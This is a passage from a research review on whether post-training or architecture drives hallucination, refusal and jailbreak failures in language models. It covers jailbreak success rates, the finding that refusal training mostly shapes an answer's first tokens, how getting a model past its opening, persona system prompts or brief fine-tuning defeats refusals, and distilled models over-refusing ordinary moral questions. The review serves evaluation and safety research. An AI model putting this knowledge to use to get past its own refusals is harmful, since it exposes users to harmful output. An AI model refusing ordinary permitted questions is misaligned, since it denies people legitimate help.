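| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2% | 3.9% | 63.2% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9% | 16.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% |

The students did not gain their teacher's knowledge of obscure facts. On SimpleQA, the distilled Qwen2.5-32B scored 21.1 points below R1. Its starting model was already 18.8 points behind, so distillation accounts for only 2.3 points of the gap. The rest comes from the starting model's smaller size and different pretraining.

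The loss also occurs without distillation. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other developers made from the same Qwen model using only reinforcement learning, did worse than the distilled version on both tests (5.9% and 58.5%).

Yao and colleagues describe lower accuracy as more hallucination, but accuracy doesn't distinguish false answers from abstentions. Their calibration measurements test the prediction about confidence more directly. They asked each question ten times and compared how often a model repeated its most common answer with how often that answer was right. The average mismatch rose only slightly, by 0.015, when Qwen2.5-14B was trained as a student of R1, and by 0.073 in Qwen3-14B, which its developers also distilled from a larger model.

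*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found that students distilled from R1 hallucinated more than instruction-tuned models of the same size on three other tests. R1 itself also did worse on those tests than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same developer without the reasoning training. The students may have inherited this weakness from R1, or training on long reasoning may cause it in any model.

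The best evidence for misplaced confidence comes from questions about events after the models' training. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction-tuned models declined to answer 24.5% of these questions, while distilled reasoning models declined only 8.2%. But the distilled models also refused 32.0% of ordinary moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned models, so distillation did not make them more likely to answer every kind of question.

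The distilled models gave more stereotyped answers (10.5% against 4.9%), and the share of safe responses to a set of adversarial harmful requests fell from 80% to 20%. But the distilled models leaked personal details from the prompt less often when examples encouraged it (49.7% against 96.5%).

Part of that fall may arise because the students never learned to refuse in the first place. According to Yao and colleagues, R1 students such as the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models started from base models without instruction tuning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1 went through reinforcement learning with a safety reward based on 106,000 labelled prompts, but that DeepSeek documents no such training for its students. Comparing these students with instruction-tuned models therefore measures missing safety training as well as any effect of distillation.

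Further distillation can supply some of the safety behavior that a distilled model lacks. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B complied with 79.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench before further safety training. Safety training on reasoning from either of two stronger teachers reduced this rate substantially, while training on the model's own reasoning reduced it only slightly. However, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students' safety did not rise in proportion to their teachers' size or capability, so a tester can't infer a student's refusals from its teacher's strength.

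## Does later training matter more than architecture for hallucination and jailbreaks?

Distillation can weaken a model's refusals without changing its architecture. Users only interact with models after post-training, so that stage may determine most of the failures they see. If it does, a tester should care more about how a developer tuned a model than about its attention or mixture-of-experts layers.

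### What each kind of post-training rewards

Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good answers. The penalty is the usual −log p for each token, so it falls as the model's replies become more like the examples. If nearly every example answers the question, the model learns to answer even when it doesn't know the facts.

Refusal training adds harmful requests, with refusals as the correct replies. The model may then refuse harmless requests that look harmful, or comply with harmful ones that don't resemble its training examples. Some developers also use preference tuning, which gives the model a preferred and a rejected reply to the same request. In a common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), the penalty falls as this quantity grows:

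log [p(refusal) / p₀(refusal)] − log [p(harmful reply) / p₀(harmful reply)]

Here p is the probability the model now gives to the whole reply, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this tuning. The log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so lowering the first token's log probability by 10 has the same effect as lowering the log probability of each of 100 tokens by 0.1. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by learning little more than to avoid the opening of a harmful reply.

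In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To train reasoning, developers often give a maths answer 1 point if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The model can therefore score higher by guessing than by saying "I don't know", which always earns 0. Benchmarks also reward guessing, but reinforcement learning uses the scores directly to update the model's weights.

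### Reinforcement learning and unanswerable questions

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether this reward makes models answer questions that have no answer. In one of their problems, the model must find which number was erased from a list of consecutive positive integers, given that the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem said the list began with 1. Without that detail, many answers are possible, but a model trained only on solvable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

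The researchers trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. The other models also refused less often. But the models seldom refused even before training, with average rates between 0 and 20% across the unanswerable tests. The test also counted only the exact reply "I don't know" as a refusal, so a model that asked for the missing information would have been scored as hallucinating.

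Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on those. The table shows how often the models gave that reply to unanswerable questions:

| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
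| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The architecture is the same within each row, and in three of the four models, changing a tenth of the data moved the refusal rate by at least 69 percentage points. Hallucination rates differed by far less in the earlier sections' matched comparisons between architectures, although those comparisons used different tests.

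The factual test set contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all the aliens are, and all the answerable questions were in maths. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. The 99% score therefore shows that the habit of answering "I don't know" spread beyond maths, but not that the model could tell which factual questions it could answer.

The new reward also has a side effect. Suppose a model thinks a problem has a chance q of being unanswerable, and that it would solve the problem with probability p if an answer exists. Answering earns (1 − q) × p on average, and refusing earns q, so refusing is better when

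q > p / (1 + p)

For p = 50%, the model should refuse once q passes 33%. For p = 5%, it should refuse once q passes about 5%, so the reward favours giving up on hard problems that do have answers. In practice the drop in accuracy was small. It was up to 5 points on school maths problems, and the largest on any test was 10 points, on a set of only 40 competition problems. The 10-point drop occurred in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had barely learned to refuse, so extra refusals probably don't explain it.

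### Hallucination in newer reasoning models

If reinforcement learning always had this effect, hallucination should have increased as developers used more of it, but OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5 models don't show a steady rise. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for the earlier o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI later found incorrect claims in 1.1% of cases for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error went from 7.3% to 8.8% to 5.8%.

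OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. Such a test can favour a newer model. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but their errors are unrelated. On the questions that the older model got wrong, its error rate is 100% and the newer model's is about 10%, although neither is better overall. How much this effect disadvantages Sol depends on how many of the flagged errors were its own.

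Anthropic's results are more mixed. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But it also found a surprising number of cases where Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

Claude Mythos 5.1 improved on one kind of hallucination but not on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it misrepresented files and user messages significantly less than earlier models did. On factual questions without a search tool, it abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, the share correct minus the share incorrect, was 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. Such a change can leave the net score the same. A model with 65% right and 8% wrong scores 0.57, and so does one with 75% right and 18% wrong, although the second gives more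 than twice as many wrong answers.

Mythos Preview, an earlier Claude model, abstained on 55.2% of the questions in a multilingual factual test by replying "Unsure" and answered 12.1% wrongly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

These models all received reinforcement learning for reasoning, so this training doesn't inevitably increase hallucination. The figures can't show what reduced hallucination, because developers may have changed the data, size and architecture between versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another version in November, so even the Mythos 5.1 figures are no longer the latest.

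Tuning seems to have more influence on whether a model answers when it lacks the relevant facts than on how many facts it has learned. For example, the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs learned its style of reasoning but not the obscure facts it can recall.

### Jailbreaks in models with the same architecture

The simplest comparison is between a pretrained model and the chat model made from it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to two such pairs. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% in the pretrained model to zero in the chat model for Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4% to 2.1% for Gemma-7B. These were plain requests, and a model that refuses them may still comply under a jailbreak attack.

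Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested seven open chat models against existing attacks. In the models' default state, the success rate of one attack ranged from 2% for Llama-2-7B-chat to 98% for a Mistral model. All seven are dense decoder-only transformers, so the broad type of architecture can't explain this difference.

Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B v1.5 are the closest pair. Both started from the pretrained Llama 2, but Vicuna's developers tuned it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. The same attack succeeded 2% of the time against Llama-2-7B-chat and 96% of the time against Vicuna. Without an attack, neither model complied with any of the harmful requests, so a test with plain requests would have rated them equally safe.

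OpenAI reports that a current model, GPT-6 Astra, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the improvement to new robustness training. Half of the fixed test prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, so the improvement isn't just from memorizing attacks seen in training. But the attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models, which puts Sol at a disadvantage. OpenAI also found that Astra did better against attackers that adapted during a conversation.

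The reverse comparison needs models with different architectures and the same safety training, and models from one family come closest to that. In the two Qwen3 models that Lai and colleagues tested, jailbreaks cut refusals by about 21 points more in the mixture-of-experts model than in the dense one, though some of that gap may come from the models' different sizes. The gap is much smaller than the 94 points between the two Llama 2 models, but the two comparisons used different attacks and judges.

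### Refusals in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then made pretrained Llama and Gemma models, which had no safety training, start their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. Both models had already learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could get nearly all of its effect by changing the opening.

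Qi and colleagues compared the chat model's next-token probabilities with the pretrained model's at each position in a set of harmful answers. The difference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

A simple example shows why this is fragile. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer 50% of the time and finishes 80% of the ones it starts, so it gives a complete harmful answer 40% of the time. If training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1%, the total falls to 0.08%, and the model looks very safe. But if anything gets it past the opening, it still finishes 80% of the time. In the real chat models, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as more of a harmful answer was already written.

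The training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example refusals don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so training never penalizes it for continuing one.

The same weakness helps explain why later fine-tuning can remove refusals so quickly, as it did in some distilled students. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on harmful answers, the rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The first few tokens of the replies changed most, and penalizing large changes to those tokens made the refusals last longer.

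Qi and colleagues also trained models on examples that begin with a harmful reply and then switch to a refusal, which often made the models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tried another way to make refusals deeper, giving three models safety training in stages and measuring how strongly it suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. Total suppression was about three times as large as after standard DPO. The effect extended past the opening, with average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rising from 3.3 to 9.0.

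*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models often detect harmful text while they are writing it. Researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into unfinished answers and examined the model's internal state there. The signal separating harmful from harmless text grew clearer as the answer went on, and it was much stronger at the markers than at the ordinary tokens the model had just written. The model therefore had the information it needed to stop, which points more to a fault in its training than to a limit on what it can represent.

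Developers can also protect the opening of an answer without retraining the model. Since Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic has generally not let outside users write the beginning of an answer for Claude to complete. The service enforces this restriction, so it no longer applies if someone runs the same weights elsewhere.

### Does a model have one attack success rate?

Park and colleagues kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Five prompts gave the model a personality, such as a conscientious or an agreeable one. None was meant to affect safety, and without an attack the models still complied with no harmful requests. These are the success rates for one attack:

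| Model | Default state | Lowest with a personality | Highest with a personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88% | 72% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 92% | 90% | 96% |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 96% | 94% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The test had 50 requests, so the rise from 2% to 58% means 29 successes instead of 1, far too large a difference to be chance. It also changes which model looks safer. Llama-2-7B-chat did better than the 13-billion-parameter version by default (2% against 14%) but much worse with the conscientious personality (58% against 14%).

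In 18 of 21 combinations of seven models and three attacks, Park and colleagues found a personality with a higher attack success rate than the default. We would expect 17 or 18 if the default were just one of six equivalent states, because one of the other five would have the highest rate about five times in six. The default therefore doesn't seem unusually safe. The size of the changes in success rate is stronger evidence of instability.

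Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. The rate for Llama-2-13B-chat rose by 50 points when it acted as a philosophy tutor and fell by 10 when it acted as a performance engineer. Rewording a prompt also changed the rate. The original prompt for an agreeable personality lowered it from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases averaged 18.4%, so a tester who tried only one version of each prompt could get even the direction of an effect wrong. The paraphrases averaged higher than the original for all five personalities, though the personalities stayed in the same order.

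These changes can be measured in the model's activations. In Llama-2-13B-chat, Park and colleagues found a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones before the model had written anything. A state's average position along this direction correlated with its attack success rate at 0.94, but there were only six states. On the job descriptions, the correlation fell to 0.61. A tester with access to the weights might use such a measure to choose which system prompts to test, but it isn't accurate enough to replace the tests.

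A single rate can reflect a large difference between models' tunings, but it doesn't describe how one of these models will behave in every product. Llama-2-7B-chat's highest rate (58%) was still far below Vicuna's lowest (94%), so the large difference between their tunings remained in every state tested. Smaller differences changed with the model's state. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar rates by default (88% and 90%), but with an extraverted personality their rates were 80% and 38%.

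The behavior of current models depends on the system prompt. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the system prompt from the company's chat service than without it. A tester can account for this by using the intended product's system prompts and reporting the highest failure rate as well as the default one.

### How architecture could change the effect of training

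Even if tuning has the larger effect, architecture could still affect how well tuning works. Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time against two untuned models with different architectures, and the same safety tuning cuts the rate to 10% in one and 30% in the other. Tuning has the larger effect, lowering the rate by 50 to 70 points, but attacks still succeed three times as often against one tuned model as against the other. Comparing the untuned models would not have revealed this difference.

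Shi and colleagues found that the same training can affect models very differently. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely learned to refuse them, while the three larger models learned to refuse most of the time. At 30%, the small model refused about 90% of unanswerable questions, so it could learn to refuse but needed more examples. All four models are decoder-only transformers, so size or pretraining is a more likely cause than architecture. Earlier tuning also matters. Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version have the same architecture, but the tuned version often learned to refuse within 50 training steps, while the base version took 100 to 150.

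There is less evidence from models whose architectures really differ. Recurrent and hybrid models gained little faithfulness from instruction tuning. In a mixture-of-experts model, ordinary safety training worked partly by sending harmful requests to different experts. Neither result shows that the finished models are less safe than transformers with the same tuning.

Diffusion models would make a good test of whether architecture matters here, because they don't have to write the beginning of an answer first. In a left-to-right model, refusal training acts on the opening of the answer because the rest depends on it. LLaDA writes nearly from left to right, so it might learn to rely on the opening in the same way. Dream can fill in words in the middle while the opening is still blank, so the same refusal examples might leave it with a different weakness.

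## How well do design choices predict scores and errors across many models?

Matched comparisons can isolate the effect of one design choice, but mostly in small models that few people use. If a design choice matters much in practice, its effect should also appear among released models. To look for such effects, some researchers try to predict a model's test scores from its design, and others check whether models with similar designs make the same mistakes.

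### Predicting scores from a model's design

The simplest predictor of a model's score is its scale, meaning its number of parameters and training tokens. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, measured how much other information about a model improves the prediction. They collected 92 open pretrained models, most of them released between 2019 and 2024, with up to 110 billion parameters. For each one they recorded three kinds of features:

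- Architecture: for example, the number of layers, the method of encoding word order, and the type of normalisation (a step that rescales the values passing between layers).
- Training data: the number of tokens and the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text.
- Sample text: properties of 5,000 to 10,000 passages that the model wrote without a prompt. These give clues to training data that the developer didn't describe.

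The predictor was a set of decision trees. Each tree sorts models by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has more than 3 billion parameters, and later trees correct the errors of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues divided the models into three groups, fitted the trees to two groups and predicted the scores of the third, then rotated the groups until they had predicted every model's scores. They started with scale alone and repeatedly added the feature that most reduced the average error, until no other feature reduced it.

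The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual scores, in percentage points, for five of the twelve benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Scale only | Scale and added features | Error removed by the added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 17% |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
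| GSM8K (school maths) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MMLU with five examples (general knowledge) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |

The added features helped on every benchmark. The smallest improvement was about 3%, on a set of maths questions called MathQA, and the largest was 28%, on Lambada.

TruthfulQA is the benchmark closest to hallucination. Guessing the median score for every model gives an average error of 3.72 points. Knowing each model's scale reduces that to 2.75, and the added features reduce it to 2.29. This error is smaller than on the other benchmarks only because the models' TruthfulQA scores are so close together. About 62% of the error from guessing the median remains, compared with 33% on GSM8K, so the same information predicts truthfulness much less well than school maths. A standard scaling formula also fits TruthfulQA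 less well, explaining 29% of the variation in its scores compared with 85% for GSM8K.

Some of the added features can't be learned from a description of the model. For TruthfulQA, the procedure chose five features, three of which describe text the model generated: how much of it resembled web pages, how complex its sentences were, and how varied its word pairs were. The other two were the share of English in the training data and the type of normalisation. Part of the improvement therefore comes from observing the model's output.

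The method could make predictions look more accurate than they would be for a new model. Liu and colleagues chose the features by how much they reduced the error on these same 92 models, so the choice may partly fit chance patterns in the sample. The sample also contains close relatives, such as Pythia-6.9B and a version of it trained on the same text with duplicates removed, and either one is easy to predict when the other is in the fitted groups. The trees can't extrapolate, because each prediction is built from the scores of models in the sample. Liu and colleagues designed them for models within the range already observed, and the strongest models of late 2026 are well outside it.

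### Data and architecture in the same regression

After scale, the most influential features mostly concerned data. Models trained on more code were better at programming but worse at several language tasks, and 15% to 25% code appeared to be the best compromise. Models whose sample text looked more like web pages did worse on TruthfulQA. Normalisation type and the method of encoding word order mattered on some benchmarks, but Liu and colleagues describe the effects of architecture other than scale as minor.

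These findings are associations between features that occur together. The fourteen TokSuite models, by contrast, were trained to differ only in their tokenizers. A developer who trains on a lot of code probably also makes other unusual choices, so Liu and colleagues tested two of their findings by training new 460-million-parameter models with the same settings but different data mixtures.

The finding about code held up fairly well. Raising the share of code from 10% to 20% reduced the average penalty, −log p, on programming solutions from 1.53 to 1.35. It also raised the penalty on Lambada from 3.41 to 3.42, so performance on language worsened as predicted, but only very slightly.

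The finding about web pages is less certain. As the share of web text rose from 30% to 50% to 90%, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 28.9% to 28.4% to 28.0%. The total drop is about 7 questions out of 817, which could easily be chance. On a second measure, which compares the probabilities of the best true answer and the best false one, the model with 50% web text did slightly better than the one with 30%. Each model had also completed only 10 billion tokens of a schedule meant for 100 billion, so the effect could differ in a finished model.

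Developers tend to release models that do well, which could make a new architecture look better than it is. Nobody can correct for models that were never released, but Liu and colleagues checked for a related problem, which is that the noisiest estimates often look the largest. They estimated each architectural feature's effect on each benchmark, allowing for scale, and then used how the size of the estimates varied with their uncertainty to work out what a noise-free estimate would be.

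The corrected effects were small. Rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, was associated with scores 1.5 points higher, and RMSNorm, a simplified normalisation, with scores 2.3 points higher. Grouped-query attention had the largest clear effect, at 3.4 points (95% interval 0.6 to 6.3). It saves memory by letting several parts of an attention layer share keys and values, so there is little reason to expect it to raise accuracy. It became common in recent models, which also tend to have better data, and this may explain the 3.4 points.

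The conclusion that architecture matters little applies only to the architectures in the sample. Liu and colleagues included only dense decoder-only transformers without post-training, which excluded mixtures of experts, state space models and instruction-tuned models. None of their benchmarks tests jailbreaks. The regression compares ways of encoding word order inside a transformer, but it can't show the effect of replacing attention with a fixed-size memory, or of the refusal training that made such a large difference between Vicuna and Llama-2-7B-chat.

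### Predicting scores from other scores

A tester who can run the model may not need to know its design to predict its scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed that a few underlying capabilities determine how well a model does on most tasks. Within one family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, each capability grows with the computation used in training:

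capability = θ × log(training computation) + ν

θ and ν depend on the model family, but performance on a new task depends only on the capabilities. Suppose one family reaches a certain level of capability with 10²² operations, and another, trained on less suitable data, needs 10²³. The theory predicts that models from the two families will perform equally well on other tasks once they reach that level. The design determines how much computation a model needs to get there, but once the tester has measured the model's capabilities, knowing its design doesn't improve the prediction.

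To see how many capabilities are needed to explain the differences between models, Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on a standard set of benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum, roughly an overall average, captured nearly 80% of the variation. A second, which emphasised maths and programming, and a third, mainly about programming, brought the total to about 97%. Within most families, the first sum rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation.

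Such capabilities also predicted performance on harder tasks. Ruan and colleagues used results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. They could also use results from models no stronger than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict how much larger models would gain from writing out their reasoning.

A model's average score therefore captures most of the information in these benchmarks, so model families differ little in their relative strengths and weaknesses on them. But the benchmarks mainly test knowledge, reasoning, programming and language. Although they include TruthfulQA, none tests resistance to jailbreaks, copying long lists or understanding misspelled Turkish. A family could have a serious weakness in one of these areas and still fit the pattern.

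### Design labels and kinds of mistake

In the study of pragmatic reasoning mentioned earlier, groups of models with different designs had similar average scores, but individual models differed widely in their scores and the kinds of mistakes they made. Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how 25 models interpret sentences with "if". Most people take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" to mean that not mowing the lawn earns no money. But they may well take "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" to mean that the pizza is there either way. In the critical questions, the condition was false. A prompt might say that John isn't hungry, quote Mary's remark about the pizza, and ask whether there is pizza in the oven. The expected answer is yes, but for a similar question about the $50 it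 is no.

None of three broad design labels reliably predicted accuracy. Open models averaged 62.6% and closed models 66.8%. Dense models averaged 63.6% and mixtures of experts 66.4%. General-purpose models, reasoning models and hybrids of the two all averaged between 63.8% and 65.3%. Accuracy varied far more within each group than between groups, with individual models ranging from 0% to 83%.

The answers nevertheless fell into two main patterns. Twelve models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and three Claude models, followed the textbook logic rule that an "if" sentence leaves open what happens when its condition is false. They tended to fail both kinds of critical question. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2, treated every "if" as "only if", which gives the expected answer about the lawn but the wrong one about the pizza. Llama 3.3 scored 97% on questions like the lawn one and 17% on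 questions like the pizza one.

By Morosi and colleagues' labels, the first group has seven dense models and five mixtures of experts, and the second has six dense models and two mixtures of experts. These models have distinct failure profiles, but a tester can't predict from the architecture label which profile a model will have.

The study is too small to show that the labels have no effect. The groups were unbalanced, and a real difference of a few points would be hard to detect among 25 models that vary so much. Some labels may also be wrong. For example, Morosi and colleagues classify GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as dense, although the developers have published little about either model's architecture.

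### When two models choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests make mistakes easy to compare, because we can check whether two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses models' published answers from two leaderboards. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions.

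When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random wrong choices would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

Random choice is a low bar, though, because wrong options aren't equally tempting. Suppose one of the three attracts 75% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 12.5% each. Two models that err independently would then agree

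0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time

The questions could therefore account for most of the 60%, even if the models don't especially resemble each other. Comparing how often different pairs of models agree is a more useful way to learn whether design matters.

Kim and colleagues answered this with a regression in which each observation was a pair of models. An average pair from Hugging Face with different companies and different architectures agreed on about 40% of its joint errors. The table shows how other properties of a pair changed the agreement, in percentage points:

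| Property of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture label | +7.6 | not recorded |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| Difference in size larger by one standard deviation | −2.2 | not recorded |
| One model is a mixture of experts | +0.1 to +0.5 (could be chance) | not recorded |

On HELM, accuracy had by far the largest effect. The regression predicts that two accurate models from different companies will give the same wrong answer to 74% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 52% for two inaccurate ones. The effect was smaller on Hugging Face, perhaps because Kim and colleagues drew those models from the 500 most accurate on the leaderboard, so their accuracy varied less.

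More accurate models may really be becoming more alike. But they also get fewer easy questions wrong, so a larger share of their errors comes from questions with one very tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would also make errors match more often, because two models that both give the correct answer would count as making the same error.

The near-zero result for mixtures of experts doesn't rule out a failure profile common to that architecture. Such a profile would make mixture-of-experts models share errors with each other, but the regression only tests whether they agree more or less with other models in general.

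### What the architecture label means

In the 7.6-point figure for a shared architecture, "architecture" means the name of the software class that loads the model, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM. The figure is therefore less direct evidence that architecture shapes errors than it appears to be.

This label separates some models with nearly the same design and groups others with different designs. Llama and Qwen2 are decoder-only transformers that differ only in details, but they have different labels. Falcon3-10B has the Llama label, although another developer trained it. Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture of experts, has the same label as the dense Phi-3 models.

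Many of the 349 models are also modified versions of the same few originals. The list includes a long series that different users made from Qwen2.5-14B, all labeled Qwen2. When two of these make the same mistake, they may have inherited it from the original's weights and training data. The 7.6 points therefore measure shared ancestry at least as much as architecture. As with distilled models, a tester would learn more from a model's lineage than from its architecture's name.

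Shared errors can suggest that two models are related even when nobody has announced it. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions. On those questions, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, compared with 97% for two Llama models known to be related. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3.

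Shared errors matter when one model grades another, because a grader that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. In tests by Kim and colleagues, graders systematically overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. Using a grader from another company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In an exploratory check, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance, at least in the two smaller of three model sizes.

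### How much does a different family help?

If models from different families make less similar errors, pairing them should leave fewer errors that both miss. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calculated how much this helps by giving two models the same false claims and counting how often both accepted one.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts. If the errors were independent, both models would accept a share of p₁ × p₂. Errors that tend to occur together add to this, by an amount that depends on their correlation, r:

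shared error = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula is exact and follows from the definition of correlation. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the standard deviation of a model's errors is √(p(1 − p)). Multiplying the two models' standard deviations together and then by r gives the covariance, which is the difference between the share of questions both models get wrong and the share expected by chance.

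Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. The formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16r. With a correlation of 0.36, which is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured in one test for pairs from the same family, the shared error is

0.04 + 0.16 × 0.36 = 9.8%

For pairs from different families, the average correlation was 0.26, which gives

0.04 + 0.16 × 0.26 = 8.2%

The correlation has fallen by more than a quarter, but the shared error has fallen by only 1.6 percentage points because the first term hasn't changed. Lowering one model's error rate from 20% to 15%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce the shared error by about as much, to 8.1%.

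The measured benefit was smaller still. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models from five families on five sets of claims. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and judge whether a claim is true. These are the results for two kinds of probe:

| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Shared error, same family | Shared error, different families |
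|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With the logistic probe, pairs of models from different families shared slightly more errors than pairs from the same family, although their errors were less correlated. This is because two of the five families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed-family pairs, so they raised that group's error rates.

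Leaving out those two families removes the imbalance. The shared error was then 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs with the logistic probe, but with the mass-mean probe it was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues also matched the models by size, the remaining benefit of mixing families was no longer distinguishable from chance. Shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing a good pair matters far more than choosing models from different families.

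Models in the same family share many design choices, including data, tokenizer and architectural details, but changing the family moved the shared error by about one point at most. The table compares families only on the errors of probes trained on labelled claims, and the models' written answers might show a larger family effect. Overall, errors in written answers were about as correlated as the probes' errors (0.25 against 0.28) at matched rates of answering "true".

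These results are compatible with the effects of 2 to 8 points that Kim and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and checked whether the models chose the same wrong option. Gorbett and colleagues used true-or-false claims, which have only one wrong answer, so they measured how often both models were wrong. Two models from one company could choose the same wrong option more often than models from different companies do, without both failing on more questions.

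### Similar stages of learning in three architectures

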